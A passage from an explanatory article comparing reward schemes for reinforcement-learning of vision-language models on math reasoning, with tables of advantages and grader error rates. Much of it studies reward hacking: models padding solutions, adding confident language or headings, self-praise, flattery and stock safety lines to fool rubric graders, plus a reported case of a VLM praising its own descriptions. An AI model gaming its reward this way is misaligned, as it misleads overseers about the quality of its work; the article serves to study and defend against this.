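With step scores, reinforcement learning barely improved accuracy over the untrained model's 49.0%. Direct step scores also failed in the URSA experiments. Ranking did best overall, with its largest gain on We-Math, where accuracy with consistent reasoning rose from 58.8% to 70.8%. The exact conversion from ranks to rewards mattered little, as four versions averaged between 53.2% and 54.7% on the stricter measure.

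Ranking itself may not have caused the improvement. The ranking applies only to right answers, while the two separate scores also apply to wrong ones. The ranking judge also receives the reference answer, unlike the judge that scores whole solutions. Scoring each right solution separately, with the reference answer available, might have worked just as well.

The researchers also graded the same solutions four times to test how stable the grades were. The variance of the reward was 0.026 when solutions were scored separately and 0.016 when they were ranked. But under ranking, a wrong answer always gets a reward of zero, so its reward never varies. The untrained model gets about half of its answers wrong, so these zeros could account for the whole difference.

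Ranking needs at most one call to the judge per question instead of one per rollout. This should save time, but the paper doesn't measure how much. It also doesn't compare the rankings with human judgements. The paper describes typical mistakes made by the separate judge that measured consistency, but doesn't report how often that judge agreed with people.

### Can good reasoning rescue a wrong answer?

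AutoRubric can give reward to a wrong answer, while PS-GRPO and ranking can't. The difference shows in the advantages for the eight triangle rollouts. The table assumes that every grader makes the right judgement, that only the lucky rollout's scores fall sharply enough for PS-GRPO to penalise it, and that AutoRubric gives equal weight to accuracy and the three criteria above:

| Rollout | Answer only | PS-GRPO | AutoRubric | Ranking |
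|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 50°, answers 70 | +1.73 | +2.33 | +2.20 | +2.50 |
| Reads 40°, answers 70 after a slip | +1.73 | +0.90 | +1.06 | +0.50 |
| Reads 50°, answers 80 after a slip | −0.58 | −0.54 | −0.07 | −0.50 |
| Reads 40°, answers 80 (five rollouts) | −0.58 | −0.54 | −0.64 | −0.50 |

All three methods reduce the credit for the lucky answer, but none removes it. Only AutoRubric helps the third rollout, which read the diagram correctly and then made a mistake. PS-GRPO and ranking discourage it as much as they discourage the rollouts that misread the diagram. With AutoRubric, the model can also learn from a group in which every answer is wrong, because some solutions may still meet more criteria than others.

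The price is that a model can gain by satisfying the judge without solving the problem. Suppose a new habit raises the share of criteria that the judge accepts by Δc but lowers accuracy by Δa. Under AutoRubric's formula, the habit pays when:

(1 − λ)Δc > λΔa

With equal weights, a model that is right 20% of the time could stop trying to answer and still earn more reward if padding its solutions raised the share of criteria accepted by more than 20 percentage points. AutoRubric partly avoids this risk because it has rubrics only for problems that an earlier version of the model usually solved, so the model would lose much more reward by giving up on them.

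If wrong answers always earn zero, a high score from the judge can't raise the reward unless the model also gets some answers right. This is the main argument for letting a reasoning score change the reward only after the answer has passed. This rule limits hacking but doesn't rule it out. Under PS-GRPO, a style that is right 45% of the time and never flagged earns 0.45 on average, while one that is right 80% of the time but always flagged earns 0.40. With ranking, the range of rewards for right answers is wider, because the top-ranked one can earn three times as much as the one ranked last.

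Easy questions are also vulnerable to reward hacking. When all eight answers are right, an answer check gives no training signal, so differences in the judge's scores determine the whole update. Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies even a slight bias towards a particular style. If the judge gives higher scores for headings or confident language, the model could learn to produce them without losing any reward for accuracy. PEARL's perception gate avoids this problem because it only scales the advantages from the answer check, which are zero in this case.

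The experiments don't settle how much harm crediting wrong answers does. Direct step scores credited them and failed in both projects. AutoRubric also credited them but improved results, and so did the separate judge's scores in *Prioritizing the Best*, at least on the consistency measure. The quality of the grader seems to matter as much as the rule for using it.

### How easily can a response fool a rubric?

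*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tries to improve the grader. Its method, RLR³, has several leading models write rubrics for each question and divides the criteria into essential and additional ones. A solution earns nothing if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. The essential criteria cover what the question asks for, so a wrong final answer should normally fail.

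For criteria with an exact answer, such as a number or a time, a text-only model extracts the value from the solution and a program checks it. The model doesn't receive the reference value during this step, because it might copy that value instead of finding the one in the solution. For the remaining criteria, the same model judges the solution against a written reference. It never receives the image, so it can't solve the problem itself and credit the solution with an answer that the solution doesn't contain.

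The researchers tested the grader on 1,000 ordinary responses and 1,000 bad ones that language models had written for the purpose. Some of the bad responses discussed the problem without giving an answer, while others used tricks such as technical jargon or elaborate algebra that supposedly simplified to the right result. The last three columns show how often the grader gave undeserved credit:

| Version of the grader | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Plausible wrong answer | Deliberate tricks |
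|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Can see the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Can see everything, including the reference values | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program to check values | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

All four versions look equally good on ordinary responses, so a developer who tested only those would miss the differences. Hiding information and using a program both help, but the standard version still accepts nearly a fifth of the deliberate tricks. The labels for the ordinary responses came from a vote among leading models, so the 95% measures agreement with that vote, not with people.

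RLR³ trained a 30-billion-parameter VLM on three data sets and raised its average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with answer-only training. Each result is from the best of ten checkpoints, selected on the same benchmarks. On many benchmarks, answer-only training levelled off or declined late in the run, while RLR³ usually held its gains for longer. This is consistent with the idea that better grading delays hacking, but we can't tell from the benchmark scores whether hacking caused the decline.

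The tricks show what a VLM could exploit, but not whether one would learn to do so in training. Vero reports a real case from 2026 in which a VLM raised its score by praising its own descriptions, although the judge was grading open-ended responses rather than mathematical reasoning. A poor check can also do harm. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, there was more hacking with a keyword check for visual evidence and less with a VLM judge, though the two checks were used on different tasks.

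The clearest evidence that models exploit rubrics comes from a text-only experiment. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes this experiment, by Mahmoud and colleagues, in which the rubric grader preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. The trained model's responses had become more complete but less concise and less accurate.

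About 90% of the weight in those rubrics was on criteria that reward a response for including something. The model could meet more of them by writing more, and it could satisfy safety criteria by adding a standard line about consulting a doctor. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, another text-only study, lists self-praise, flattery and excessive length as typical exploits of rubrics, and notes that they are harder to detect than the rule-breaking that affects answer checks.

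AutoRubric's criteria also reward a solution for including particular steps and don't penalise false statements elsewhere. Its model wrote longer solutions than the one trained only on answers. The researchers interpret the extra length as fuller reasoning, and the model's higher strict accuracy supports this. But the model could also have added steps because they might meet more criteria, and neither accuracy measure would detect that.

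*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a remedy for text-only models. At each training step, it randomly removes some criteria and uses the rest to grade every response to a question, so the model can't keep optimising for the same list. This seems best suited to long rubrics with generic criteria such as "uses clear language". With only three or four criteria per problem, as in AutoRubric, removing half could easily leave out the criterion that would have caught the misreading.
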